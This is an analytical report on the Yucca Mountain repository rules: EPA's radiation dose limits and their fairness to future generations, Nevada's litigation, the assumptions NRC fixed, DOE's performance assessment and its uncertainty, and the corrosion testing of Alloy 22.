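The Academy's committee wrote that a single limit for all time would fit the principle that later people should face no greater risk than people would accept today. But it left the choice between that principle and "some other expression" of fairness between generations to social judgment. EPA relied on the possibility of choosing another expression.

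By EPA's figures, the risk of fatal cancer from a dose of 15 mrem is about 1 in 116,000 for each year of exposure, and from 100 mrem about 1 in 17,000. The higher risk is nearly six times the top of the range the Academy had suggested as a starting point. The Las Vegas Sun (2008) reported watchdog groups' estimate that 1 in 125 people who spent 70 years near the site at the higher limit could get cancer. EPA's figures give about 1 in 250 for the same 70 years, but they count only fatal cancers, which probably explains much of the difference. EPA replied that the risk would be lower, partly because people would live near the site for fewer years. DOE called the risk negligible compared with the risks of daily life, and said it was designing the repository to release far less than the rule allowed.

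In 2005 EPA drew on writers who held that duties to future generations weaken with time. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the US government on management, argued in 1997 that concrete near-term hazards should take priority over hypothetical long-term ones. Sweden's National Council for Nuclear Waste thought the present generation could ensure an equal quality of life for its successors for about 150 years, and basic needs for about 150 years after that. For anyone later, it should avoid endangering the possibility of life. EPA argued that a 15 mrem limit for a million years would put the interests of people in the very distant future above those of the living, who also need somewhere to put the waste. It acknowledged the opposite view in Swiss regulations, that future doses should be lower because the present generation gets the benefit of nuclear power.

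By 2008 EPA relied less on this reasoning. It said it accepted that there was a duty to later generations but doubted that people agreed on what the duty was or how long it lasted. Its main reply was that regulators consider 100 mrem safe for the public today, so people in the far future would get "comparable, if not identical" protection.

This is only partly true, because 100 mrem is meant to cover a person's total exposure from many artificial sources. Regulators usually allow any one source only a fraction of that limit, a practice called apportionment. The State of Nevada accused EPA of adopting the international limit without this safeguard. EPA answered that there were no other significant sources near Yucca Mountain, and that predicting future ones would be speculation. It added that NRC's 100 mrem limit applies to each licensed operation separately, although some types of facility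 must meet stricter limits.

People today also benefit from a long-standing principle that exposure should be kept to a minimum, not merely below the limit. In July 2026 NRC proposed to abandon that principle, as McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. If NRC does, EPA's comparison will become more accurate, but only because people today will have less protection.

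A dose of 100 mrem would do a person as much harm in the year 20,000 as in the year 5,000. The case for a higher limit in the later period therefore has to rest on how uncertain the calculation is, and by 2008 that was mostly what EPA argued. Whether that is fair depends on how uncertainty should be treated when other people will bear the risk. EPA thought a strict limit would require more than science could provide, while its critics thought that people who create a risk they cannot measure should leave a wider margin.

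### Nevada's second lawsuit

Nevada filed its petition with the D.C. Circuit on October 10, 2008, ten days after EPA signed the rule. Besides the objections already described, Nevada argued that the rule again contradicted the Academy's recommendations and the 2004 ruling. It warned that the peak could come much earlier than EPA projected if the metal barriers failed early. It also said EPA had exceeded its authority by limiting which events NRC could consider after 10,000 years, which Nevada thought was for NRC to decide. When NRC adopted matching rules in March 2009, Nevada challenged those too.

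The court has not decided either case. On March 3, 2010, DOE asked NRC for permission to withdraw its application. A week later the State of Nevada (2010) asked the judges to suspend both lawsuits, and they agreed. An NRC licensing board refused DOE's request that June, according to a later joint motion by NRC and the other parties, but the licensing proceeding was then suspended and the lawsuits stayed on hold. In November 2022 the State of Nevada (2022) told the court that the application was still pending and that nobody knew whether hearings would resume. The court had not set a date for argument.

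The project has not resumed since. Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, described the site as uncompleted and abandoned. In August 2026, Nevada's senators prepared a bill to rule it out permanently. The bill was in line with the White House's own plans for nuclear waste, as Portuondo (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.

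## What the rules fixed because nobody could predict it

To compare a projected dose with the limits, DOE had to know who would receive it, how that person would live, and what might have happened to the repository by then. Research could narrow some of these questions, but the Academy had said nobody could predict how people would live. EPA and NRC therefore wrote answers into their regulations, and DOE had to use them in its performance assessment.

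### The person at the well

EPA's current rule, in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, defines the reasonably maximally exposed individual (RMEI) as a person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area and drinks two litres of water a day from wells there. This person has the average diet and living habits of today's Amargosa Valley residents, based on surveys.

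EPA (2001) rejected the small group the Academy had recommended because, if analysts scattered its members over a wide area, many would receive no dose and lower the average. It preferred a composite person, the RMEI, with average values for most habits and high ones for the few that matter most. Two litres of local water a day is high because people also drink things that come from elsewhere. Some commenters wanted a subsistence farmer instead, but EPA knew of none in Amargosa Valley. The RMEI keeps a garden and may earn a living from other work.

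NRC also fixed the amount of water the RMEI's community pumps at 3,000 acre-feet (about 3.7 billion litres) a year. If the wells captured all the radioactive material that arrived in a year, the RMEI's 730 litres of drinking water would contain about one five-millionth of it. If the community pumped half as much water and still captured all the material, its concentration in the water would double. The projected dose therefore depends as directly on the assumed water use as on how much the repository leaks.

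The Paiute and Shoshone tribes asked EPA to consider their traditional gathering in the area. EPA answered that the springs they used, about 30 kilometres away, probably drew on a deeper aquifer that the repository was unlikely to contaminate. It added that occasional use would give a lower dose than living above the contamination all year. Another commenter said it was arrogant to assume that future people would all be like people today. EPA agreed that many futures were possible, and even that its RMEI, the hypothetical person whose dose the rule limited, was speculative, but it thought that a decision needed some limit on speculation.

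### Eighteen kilometres south

The controlled area may cover up to 300 square kilometres. It can extend 18 kilometres south of the repository, but no more than five kilometres in any other direction. EPA first proposed placing the RMEI at the Lathrop Wells crossroads, about 20 kilometres away, but moved it two kilometres closer because the county planned to develop the land in between.

Some commenters wanted the RMEI at the edge of the repository, where the water could be more contaminated. EPA replied that a person there would probably receive a lower dose. The water table is about 100 metres deep 20 kilometres from the repository but a few hundred metres deep at five kilometres, so EPA expected people closer in to pump water for their households but not for crops. DOE's draft environmental impact statement supported this, projecting a lower peak dose for somebody five kilometres away who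 only drank the water than for somebody 20 kilometres away who also ate food grown with it.

This comparison holds only if nobody close to the mountain irrigates. Someone who irrigated there could get both the more contaminated water and the contaminated food. The D.C. Circuit (2004) relied on EPA's figures for the cost of irrigation when it upheld the boundary. The court acknowledged that a community could live inside the controlled area on local water, and that signs and guards would not keep people out for the whole compliance period. But EPA needed only a reasonable basis to think such settlement unlikely, and courts give agencies wide latitude in drawing such lines.

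The judges called it "odd" to assume that present economic conditions would last indefinitely, and the assumption is a weakness. EPA had said that nobody could predict human activities or the economy, so it could show only that farming near the mountain is unlikely at today's costs and prices. Cheaper energy or more expensive food could change that within decades. The 18-kilometre boundary is easier to defend as a policy choice than as a forecast, and EPA described the RMEI as more a test of the repository than a prediction of who would be exposed.

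### Society as it was in 2008

In all its analyses, DOE also had to assume that society, human biology, knowledge, technology and the living environment would stay as they were when it applied for a licence in June 2008. Only geology, the movement of water and the climate could change, and DOE had to base those changes on "cautious, but reasonable assumptions".

Under this rule, DOE could not take credit for a future cure for cancer, and Nevada could not demand a stricter design in case later people were more sensitive to radiation. In 2001 EPA had cited the possibility of human evolution over a million years as a reason to stop at 10,000 years. After the court required a longer period, EPA kept the assumption that people would not change and applied it to a period a hundred times as long.

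### One borehole

Future people might also drill into the repository by accident. The number of boreholes, their depth and their purpose depend on how people will live, so EPA took an idea from the Academy's report and prescribed a single accident. In it, someone exploring for groundwater with the methods common in the region today drills through a corroded waste package into the aquifer below. Nobody seals the hole carefully, and it slowly degrades.

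DOE had to work out the earliest time at which a package would be corroded enough for the drillers to hit it without noticing. It then calculated the RMEI's dose from waste that travelled down the hole to the groundwater, and compared that dose with the usual two limits. This test was separate from the main performance assessment, which left out human intrusion.

The scenario is severe because DOE had to assume a direct hit, however improbable. But it is also lenient, because it assumes only one borehole in a million years and excludes waste that the drill brings to the surface, and therefore any dose to the drillers. The result can show whether a single puncture would ruin the repository's performance, but it does not measure the total risk from drilling.

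### A constant climate after 10,000 years

More rain at the surface means more water in the tunnels, and over a million years the climate will probably pass through several ice ages. EPA thought nobody could predict their timing, so it let DOE assume a constant climate from year 10,000 onwards and left NRC to set the values for that climate.

NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), which amended the licensing rules in 10 CFR Part 63, set the figure as a rate of deep percolation, the draining of water down through the rock towards the repository. The rate must be between 10 and 100 millimetres a year, averaged over the repository's area. In each run of its model, DOE would draw one value from this range and use it until year one million.

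The range came from Stothoff and Walter (2007), two researchers at the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. They used the cycles of the Earth's orbit to construct sequences of glacial and warmer stages, each lasting 500 to 40,000 years, with 162 to 581 millimetres of precipitation a year. They then estimated how much water would soak in at about 16,000 points across the mountain. The long-term averages roughly followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, with a mean of 41 millimetres and a standard deviation of 33. NRC cut off the lowest and highest 5 percent, which lowered the mean to 37. The final rule allowed for much wetter extremes than the range NRC had proposed in 2005, which was 13 to 64 millimetres with a mean of 32, but it was only slightly wetter on average.

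One commenter objected that assuming a constant climate could miss the worst case, in which a long dry period corrodes the packages and a wet period then washes the waste out. NRC replied that this kind of corrosion was likely mainly in the first few thousand years, while the packages were hot. It had also run its own repository model with cyclical and constant climates and found similar doses. It added that even 100,000 years without rain would change the million-year average by only 10 percent.

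Commenters disagreed about how global warming would affect Yucca Mountain. One expected more violent storms and more water, while another expected a long delay before the next ice age and a drier mountain. NRC expected the human influence on climate to be strongest before year 10,000 and to fade afterwards, and thought its range was wide enough to cover either outcome.

### Deciding what to leave out

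A performance assessment cannot include everything that might happen in a million years. DOE began with a list of features, events and processes, such as faults, earthquakes and corrosion, and could remove an item if it was too improbable or made too little difference.

EPA set the probability threshold in 2001 at 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, and restated it in 2008 as 1 in 100 million a year. The assessment was to leave out anything less likely, such as a catastrophic meteor impact or a new volcano outside the known volcanic areas. The estimated chance of a volcano breaking through the repository was close to that threshold.

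An event with the same chance p every year has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of happening at least once in n years. For an event exactly at the threshold, that is 1 − (0.99999999)^1,000,000, or about 1 percent over a million years.

| Chance per year | Chance in 10,000 years | Chance in 1 million years | Role of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | Anything rarer stays out of the groundwater and drilling tests |
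| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | Anything rarer stays out of every test |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Threshold that some commenters wanted |

Commenters argued that the probability threshold should be a hundred times lower because the compliance period had become a hundred times longer. EPA answered that nobody could estimate such small probabilities from the evidence at the site, where the rock is only 10 to 12 million years old. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion would probably never have happened in the Earth's history.

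That is a good reason for a threshold, but it does not show that the excluded events are harmless. An event with a 1 percent chance of having happened adds 1 percent of its dose to the mean, so it would have to give the RMEI about 10,000 mrem a year to raise the mean to the later limit of 100 mrem by itself. Few events could do that. But the threshold applies to each event separately, and the chance that at least one of several excluded events happens could be well above 1 percent.

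DOE could also drop a more probable item if including it would not significantly change the results in the first 10,000 years. This was risky for slow processes, because a process that will destroy the packages in year 200,000 may have made no difference by year 10,000.

EPA therefore required DOE to include four effects in its projections out to a million years, whatever the early results showed. EPA chose earthquakes, volcanic activity and climate change because the Academy had said they could alter the repository's performance within limits scientists could estimate. It added general corrosion, the gradual thinning of metal over its whole surface. A waste package will probably fail first at small holes, which let water in but let little waste out. General corrosion was the main process likely to open the package wide, and so to determine when most of the waste could escape.

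Processes that DOE had included for the first 10,000 years stayed in the later calculation, but DOE could leave out the rest for the whole million years. DOE had checked the omitted processes and gave three kinds of reason why they would not matter later. Some were minor beside a process already in the model, some would spread the releases over a longer time and so lower the peak, and some would weaken as the repository cooled. These reasons are plausible, but they came from the applicant, and the rule did not let NRC add other late processes. EPA had considered allowing this but decided against it, partly to give DOE certainty. NRC confirmed that DOE could ignore a nuclear chain reaction in the waste, or corrosion by microbes, at all later times if it had validly excluded them for the first 10,000 years.

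### The argument over fixed assumptions

If the rules had left people's future habits open, DOE could have proposed a town that pipes in clean water, and Nevada could have proposed a farming village at the foot of the mountain. No experiment could have shown which was right, and NRC had three or four years to decide. Fixing the assumptions prevented that dispute and gave every design the same test. NRC also argued that rulemaking let anyone comment on the assumptions, and that fixing them kept "unbounded speculation" out of the assessment.

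A finding of compliance therefore partly reflects the assumptions in the rules. If DOE projected a dose of 5 mrem, somebody with the habits of 2008, living 18 kilometres away, would receive about 5 mrem if the model was right. The spread of results around that figure would leave out all uncertainty about where and how people will live, so it would be narrower than it should be. The projected dose may be too high because the rules assume the RMEI always lives over the worst contamination, or too low because they assume nobody farms closer to the repository. Working out the net effect would require the predictions that the rules were written to avoid.

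Nevada's main complaint was procedural. It told NRC that the proposed rule settled eight factual questions about one site, including the percolation rate and the effects of earthquakes, and that the state had a legal right to contest such facts at a licensing hearing. NRC replied that these were assumptions for a test, not findings of fact, and that an agency may generally choose whether to settle an issue by rule or at a hearing.

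NRC's answer is convincing for diet and drilling, where there would have been no evidence to weigh at a hearing. It is weaker for the mountain and the metal, which scientists can study. In the 2009 rule, NRC declares that the methods DOE uses for the first 10,000 years "are considered sufficient" for the remaining 990,000, but a regulation cannot make that true. NRC also defended issuing the percolation range without formal peer review by saying that the range had only a limited effect on the dose. If so, NRC could have left the range to the hearing with little risk.

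NRC pointed out that anyone could petition it to change an outdated rule, and that a party to the hearing could ask it to waive one that no longer served its purpose. But these remedies shift the burden of proof to Nevada, which would first have to persuade NRC to reopen the question of the percolation rate. Without the rule, DOE would have had to defend its rate at the hearing.

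## How the performance assessment turned rock, metal and water into a dose

The rules specified whom DOE had to protect, where that person lives and which events to consider. DOE still had to calculate how much radioactive material would reach the person's well, and when. It called this calculation the Total System Performance Assessment, or TSPA. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its 2008 licence application, gives the highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years as 0.24 mrem a year, against a limit of 15. That figure is an average over many possible futures, a few of which would bring doses of hundreds of millirem.

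### From rain to a hole in the metal

DOE built the TSPA by linking eight smaller models, so that the results of one became the inputs of the next. A program called GoldSim ran the linked models. Some of the smaller models, such as the three-dimensional model of water moving through the mountain, were too slow to run thousands of times, so DOE ran them in advance and stored the results in tables for GoldSim to look up.

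The performance assessment starts with rain. For the first 10,000 years, DOE used three climates in succession: today's, a monsoon climate, and a cooler, wetter climate leading into an ice age. After that, it used the percolation rates in NRC's proposed rule. Some of the water that reaches the level of the tunnels drips into them, and the rest stays in the rock. In DOE's model, water dripped onto about 40 percent of the waste packages while the tunnels were intact, and 69 percent once they had collapsed.

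The model repository held 11,629 packages, too many to follow one by one, so DOE sorted them into 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 groups. It divided the site into five zones according to how much water reached them. Within each zone, it separated packages under drips from dry ones, and packages of commercial spent fuel from "codisposal" packages, which hold glass from reprocessing together with DOE's own spent fuel.

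The next models estimated how long the metal would last. The drip shields are titanium plates 15 millimetres thick, and DOE expected them to last about 300,000 years if corrosion were the only damage. Its 90 percent range was narrow, from 280,000 to 312,000 years, and in any one run all the shields failed at the same time. Each package has an outer shell of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, around a stainless steel vessel. DOE calculated only a 5 percent chance that corrosion would breach any package in the first 170,000 years. By year one million, it expected 57 percent of packages to have cracks, mostly in the lid welds, and about 9 percent to have larger holes where general corrosion had eaten through the shell.

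How waste escapes depends on the type of opening. Water does not flow through a fine crack, so dissolved waste can only diffuse out through a thin film of moisture. Water can run in through a larger hole and carry waste out.

### From the package to the well

How fast a substance escapes depends on its chemistry. Technetium-99 and iodine-129 dissolve easily and hardly stick to rock or rust, so they escape quickly through even a small crack. Plutonium-242 and neptunium-237 dissolve poorly, and much of what dissolves sticks to the rusting steel inside the package, so they escape slowly, and in larger amounts as the openings in the package grow.

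One run that DOE described in detail, from its test of accidental drilling, shows how different the journeys can be. Waste leaves a punctured package and travels 190 metres down a borehole. Water moves through the fractures there at about 82 metres a year, so it could cover the distance in less than three years, and the technetium keeps pace with it. Dissolved plutonium soaks into the surrounding rock and sticks. The standard formula for the delay is

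R = 1 + ρK/θ

where ρ is the density of the rock, K measures how strongly the substance sticks to it, and θ is the share of the rock's volume that water fills. With DOE's values (1.98 grams per cubic centimetre, about 115 millilitres per gram, and 0.15), R is about 1,500, so plutonium moves through the rock about 1,500 times more slowly than the water does. By year one million, less than 0.4 percent of the dissolved plutonium-242 that had left the package had also left the borehole.

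Some plutonium, however, attaches permanently to colloids, particles small enough to stay suspended in the water. In the model, these colloids do not enter the pores of the rock around the borehole, and they travel almost as fast as the technetium. The projected plutonium dose therefore depends heavily on how much of the plutonium DOE assigned to colloids.

At the end of the chain, DOE dissolved each year's arrivals at the 18-kilometre boundary in the 3,000 acre-feet of water that the rules prescribe:

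dose = (yearly release ÷ 3,000 acre-feet) × conversion factor

The conversion factor, different for each radioactive substance, covers drinking the water, eating food grown with it and breathing contaminated dust.

### Defects, earthquakes and magma

DOE sorted possible futures into four scenario classes. In the nominal class, only ordinary processes such as corrosion occur. The other three cover earthquakes, igneous activity (magma), and packages or shields with manufacturing defects. DOE split each of these three in two, which made seven cases to calculate, including the nominal class.

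| Scenario class | Case | What DOE assumed | Share of mean dose in year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Corrosion alone | No defects, earthquakes or magma | None |
| Early failure | Faulty package | An undetected defect leaves it open from the start | About 1% or less |
| Early failure | Faulty drip shield | Drips corrode the whole surface of the package below | About 0.1% or less |
| Seismic | Ground shaking | Dents lead to cracks; rarely, a package ruptures | 71% |
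| Seismic | Fault movement | Shifting rock breaks the packages on the fault | About 1% or less |
| Igneous | Magma in the tunnels | It destroys every package and drip shield | 27% |
| Igneous | Eruption | Packages in the vent go into the air with the ash | About 0.1% or less |

Earthquakes dominate the early dose because they are much more likely than magma. DOE expected about four earthquakes strong enough to cause damage in 10,000 years, and about 430 in a million years, but few of them would actually cause any. For codisposal packages, the more vulnerable kind, the expected number of damaging earthquakes in the first 10,000 years was less than 0.075. A commercial fuel package had only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of damage in that time, so DOE left those packages out of the early earthquake calculation.

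The chance of magma reaching the repository was about 1.7 in 100 million a year, only just above the threshold for including an event in the assessment. Magma still contributed more than a quarter of the early dose because DOE assumed that a single intrusion would ruin all the packages at once.

A real future could include a defect, several earthquakes and a magma intrusion. DOE calculated the extra dose from each of these three kinds of event separately and added the results, rather than modelling all eight possible combinations, including the one in which none occurs. In general this overestimates the total, because waste that has already leaked after an earthquake is no longer there for magma to release. But adding could underestimate the dose if one kind of damage made another worse. DOE recognised one important case, that corroded metal breaks more easily, so it calculated corrosion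 and ground shaking together for the period after 10,000 years.

### Averaging over chance and over ignorance

DOE distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as the year an earthquake strikes, and more research will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that has a definite value, such as how fast Alloy 22 corrodes at a given temperature, and research can reduce it.

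Write D(τ | a, e) for the dose in year τ if chance events turn out in a particular way, a, and the uncertain inputs have a particular set of values, e. DOE first held e fixed and averaged over everything that chance might do, weighting each outcome by its probability p:

D̄(τ | e) = ∫ D(τ | a, e) p(a | e) da

This is the expected dose for one set of inputs. DOE repeated the calculation for 300 sets, e₁ to e₃₀₀, and took the ordinary average:

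mean dose in year τ ≈ (1/300) × [D̄(τ | e₁) + D̄(τ | e₂) + … + D̄(τ | e₃₀₀)]

For earthquakes over a million years, DOE did the first step by drawing 30 random futures for each of the 300 sets of inputs, which took 9,000 runs. A magma intrusion has less than a 2 percent chance of happening in a million years, so 30 random futures would usually contain none. DOE instead calculated the dose from intrusions at ten chosen dates, estimated the doses for dates in between, and weighted each dose by the probability of an intrusion at that date.

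DOE chose the 300 sets by Latin hypercube sampling. It divided the possible values of each uncertain input, such as a corrosion rate, into 300 slices that were equally likely to contain the true value, and drew one value from each slice. It then combined the values at random into 300 sets, each containing one value of every input. Ordinary random sampling would miss about 110 of the 300 slices for any given input and draw several values from others. Latin hypercube sampling uses every slice exactly once, which guarantees that very high and very low values appear.

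It does not guarantee that every important combination appears. Ten inputs that can each be high or low have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than 300. DOE checked for this kind of error by repeating its calculations with three separate samples. For the nominal case it also tried a sample of 1,000, and it judged the results stable. These checks are good evidence that 300 sets were enough to calculate the average, but they don't test whether DOE chose the right range for each input.

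### What an average can hide

Suppose an event has a chance of 1 in 100 million each year, and would give people 1,000 mrem a year for the following 10,000 years. In any year after the first 10,000, the chance that people are living through its effects is about 10,000 × 1/100,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The event therefore adds 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 mrem a year to the expected dose. People would actually receive either nothing from it or 1,000 mrem a year, which is ten times the limit for that period.

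The magma case works the same way. Magma supplied 27 percent of the mean dose of 0.24 mrem in year 10,000, or about 0.065 mrem. The expected number of intrusions by then was 0.00017. Dividing the dose by that number gives roughly 380 mrem a year for someone living after an intrusion, about 25 times the early limit. The underlying technical report, Sandia National Laboratories' *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* (2008), gives the whole range of doses for one of the 300 sets of inputs. For that set, the expected dose from magma in year 10,000 is about 0.05 mrem, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dose above roughly 180 mrem.

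The average is still the right measure under EPA's assumption about cancer risk, which implies that a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 mrem is as dangerous as a certain dose of 0.1 mrem. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would have to reject every site where a terrible outcome is possible, however unlikely. But using the average means treating a small harm to many generations as equal to a large harm to a few unlucky ones, and some people would reject that. Readers can judge for themselves when a report gives both the average and the dose that would follow an intrusion, as Sandia's report does in its appendix.

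Averaging over uncertain failure dates can also lower the peak of the mean dose curve. Suppose all the packages will fail together and give a dose of 100 mrem a year for 100,000 years, starting in either year 200,000 or year 600,000, with equal probability. The mean dose never rises above 50 mrem a year, although people will receive 100 whichever date is right. If DOE then discovered the true date, the highest mean dose would double. The compliance test uses the highest point on the mean curve, so ignorance about timing can make a repository look safer. For a person living in a particular year of either period, 50 mrem is still the correct expected dose, but it understates the highest dose that any generation will receive.

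DOE also ranked the 300 expected doses in each year to find the median and the 95th percentile, which 15 of the 300 exceed. These figures describe only uncertainty about the inputs, because DOE had already averaged over chance events, such as intrusions of magma, to get each expected dose. A 95th percentile of 1 mrem in some year would therefore not mean that people had a 95 percent chance of receiving less than 1 mrem.

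### The doses DOE reported

Corrosion alone produced no dose in the first 10,000 years. The mean dose in that period was highest in year 10,000, at 0.24 mrem. Earthquakes and magma caused almost all of that dose, and about half of it was from technetium-99.

For the later period, DOE compared its median dose with the 350 mrem limit in EPA's 2005 proposal, because EPA had not yet issued the final rule. The median peaked at 0.96 mrem. The final rule instead set a limit of 100 mrem on the mean dose, which peaked at about 2 mrem. The mean was about twice the median because a minority of the 300 sets of inputs gave much higher doses than the rest.

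Ground shaking and magma contributed almost equally to the mean dose at its peak, when plutonium-242 and neptunium-237 together supplied about 52 percent of it. Without earthquakes or magma, corrosion would have produced a mean dose that peaked at about 0.5 mrem, around year 730,000.

The mean dose was highest in year one million, the last year for which DOE calculated it. The peak may therefore come after the compliance period, though that would not affect whether the repository met the rule.

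The mean dose could have been 60 times higher in the first period, or about 50 times higher in the second, and still have met the limit. DOE also made many assumptions that it considered pessimistic, such as the loss of every package in an intrusion. Only a large error could change the outcome, but errors of that size are possible when one barrier provides most of the protection, and DOE's own projections had changed by about as much in the previous six years.

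### Why the projected peak fell

DOE's viability assessment of 1998, an early study of whether the project was worth pursuing, projected a peak dose of about 300 mrem a year, some 300,000 years after closure. Its assessment for the site recommendation in 2000 again gave several hundred mrem a year. The final environmental impact statement of 2002 put the peak mean dose at about 150 mrem a year, around 480,000 years after closure, which would have exceeded the limit that EPA adopted in 2008. By then, the projected peak had fallen to about 2 mrem a year.

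The design is part of the explanation. The 1998 packages had ordinary steel on the outside and Alloy 22 on the inside, with no drip shields in the basic plan. DOE then moved the Alloy 22 to the outside and added titanium shields. These changes greatly delayed the first leaks but did less to lower the peak dose, which came after most of the packages had failed, so the projections of 2000 and 2002 were still very high.

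The later fall owed much to DOE making the metal's general corrosion rate depend on temperature in 2008, so that corrosion slowed as the waste cooled. Uncertainty about this temperature effect accounted for most of the uncertainty in the nominal dose. In the model, only about 9 percent of packages had corroded through after a million years, so most of the plutonium and neptunium stayed inside unless magma reached the packages. The laboratory evidence for such slow corrosion was therefore among the most important in the application.

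Specialists in radiation protection had also revised their estimate of how much harm neptunium does when swallowed. Neptunium had accounted for much of the dose in the earlier projections, and the new factor for converting the amount swallowed into a dose was about a tenth of the old one. The same quantity of neptunium in the same well would therefore have counted as a much smaller dose in 2008 than in 2002, even if nothing about the repository had changed.

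The projected peak fell by a factor of about 75 in six years, although the mountain itself had not changed. The fall is not suspicious in itself, since new data and better models ought to change a projection. But it suggests that the true uncertainty was wider than any single assessment could show, because the spread of results in each one reflected only the models and ranges that DOE was using at the time.

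### One limit for the whole system

Before NRC relied on a single calculation, its general repository rules of 1983 set a separate test for each main barrier. The packages had to contain the waste almost completely for at least 300 to 1,000 years. After that, no more than about one part in 100,000 of the waste could escape from the engineered barriers each year. Under the conditions that existed before the waste went in, groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the repository to the outside environment.

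In its 2001 rules for Yucca Mountain, NRC dropped these numbers and relied on the dose limit. Its main reason was that people's safety depends on what the whole repository releases. A site might fail the test for groundwater travel time and still protect people very well because its packages were excellent or its rock chemically held the waste. The Academy's committee had similarly warned in 1995 that separate requirements could lead to a worse overall design. By 2001 NRC also thought performance assessment had improved enough to judge the whole system.

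DOE still had to use at least one engineered and one natural barrier, identify the important barriers, and explain what each could do and the evidence for it, but no barrier had to reach a minimum score. NRC's staff were to examine this description before the rest of the performance assessment.

Nevada objected that the 1982 Act required a system of multiple barriers, and that without a required minimum contribution from the rock, DOE could rely almost entirely on metal. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2004. The Act requires multiple barriers but does not set how much each must contribute, and the judges found NRC's reasons for the change adequate.

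Nevada's technical point holds despite the legal answer. Suppose one repository's metal lets through a hundredth of the waste, and its rock lets through a hundredth of that. A second repository's metal lets through one ten-thousandth, and its rock stops nothing. Both release one ten-thousandth of the waste, so they would get the same result in a test of the total. A test of each barrier would distinguish them, which matters because if the metal turned out to be useless, the first repository would release a hundredth of its waste and the second would release all of it.

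DOE's magma case removes all the packages and drip shields at once but leaves the rock unchanged, because DOE had concluded that magma would not significantly affect the natural barrier below the tunnels. The rock still held back most of the plutonium, but the resulting average dose of roughly 380 mrem a year in year 10,000 suggests that Yucca Mountain could not have met the early limit without the metal.

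NRC was right that its old numerical limits were poor measures of safety. Groundwater travel time, for instance, is a poor guide to how fast plutonium moves, because plutonium sticks to rock. But the old limits made a repository less dependent on any one estimate being correct. A description of each barrier provides the same protection only if reviewers are willing to refuse a licence because of it, and the rules gave them no numerical limit to judge it against.

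### Running the model again

When the government shut down the project in 2010, it moved the computers, software and databases behind the TSPA to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Sandia had been the lead laboratory for the part of the application covering the period after the repository's closure. It has since rerun the model several times, and work to keep the system usable continued until at least 2018.

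In the fullest published account, *Reproduction of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-LA Model Runs* (2015), Hadgu, Appel and colleagues installed the original version of GoldSim on a new cluster of 32 servers and ran all the cases from the archived files. On average, the total mean dose differed from the archived value by 0.004 percent over 10,000 years and by 0.049 percent over a million. The largest average difference for any single case was about 0.1 percent. They attributed the differences mainly to rounding.

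This shows that the archive is complete enough to use and that the published doses come from the model and inputs DOE submitted. The check matters because the application depended on tens of thousands of runs and several programs, and a mistake in copying or combining results could have gone unnoticed. With a usable archive, NRC or DOE could also return to the calculation if licensing resumed. Hadgu and colleagues gave this kind of readiness as their purpose.

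The rerun could not test whether the doses were right. It used the same equations, input ranges and method of drawing random values, so a corrosion rate ten times too low would have produced the same wrong dose in 2015 as in 2008. Any process that DOE had left out would still have been missing. An independent team that built its own model from the field and laboratory data would provide a stronger check, as NRC's separate repository model did to some extent, but both teams could still share a mistaken idea of how the mountain works.

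The 2015 work also left out DOE's studies of which uncertain inputs mattered most. Appel and Hadgu (2016) took those up in *Reproduction of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-LA Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses*. By then, the original version of the software, GoldSim, was incompatible with newer ones, and its makers had warned that future versions of Windows might not run it.

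## Short experiments, long extrapolations and whether the model can be validated

The 2015 rerun repeated DOE's arithmetic but could not test the inputs. One of the most important inputs was the corrosion rate of Alloy 22. DOE's main tests of the metal lasted a little over five years, and the million-year compliance period was about 200,000 times as long. DOE also had to estimate how much water moves through the mountain, and its basic understanding of that flow changed while it was studying the site. Both problems are relevant to a wider dispute over whether anyone can validate such a model, meaning test whether it represents the real system well enough for its use.

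### Five years in hot salt water

Alloy 22 is mostly nickel, with chromium, molybdenum and a little tungsten. It resists corrosion because an oxide film forms on its surface and repairs itself after a scratch. The film is only nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, as Sagüés and Di Bella noted in *Proceedings From an International Workshop on Long-Term Passive Behavior* (2001). Industry had used the alloy for only about 25 years, according to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2003), a panel of scientists that Congress created to review DOE's work.

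DOE kept small pieces of the metal in tanks at 60 or 90°C, some under salty water and some in the vapour above it. The water imitated groundwater in three states: dilute, concentrated and alkaline, and concentrated and acidic. After five years, technicians cleaned and weighed about 120 pieces to calculate how much metal they had lost. Half the pieces had a crevice, a tight gap where corrosion often starts. At 60°C these lost an average of 7.5 nanometres a year, and the highest rate in any condition was about 24. At the average rate, the metal loses about 37 nanometres in five years, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Under the microscope, the grooves from machining still looked sharp.

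DOE based its model on the creviced pieces, which generally corroded two to five times faster than the plain ones. Part of that difference was probably a measurement error that overstated corrosion and so made the model more cautious. DOE had polished only one side of the creviced pieces beforehand, so the final cleaning removed old oxide from the other side, and the lost weight was counted as corrosion.

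To get from five years to a million, DOE assumed that at any given temperature the rate never changes. It considered this pessimistic, because the film on such metals usually becomes more protective with age. It then adjusted the rate for temperature with a standard formula:

rate at T = rate at 60°C × exp[−(E/R)(1/T − 1/333)]

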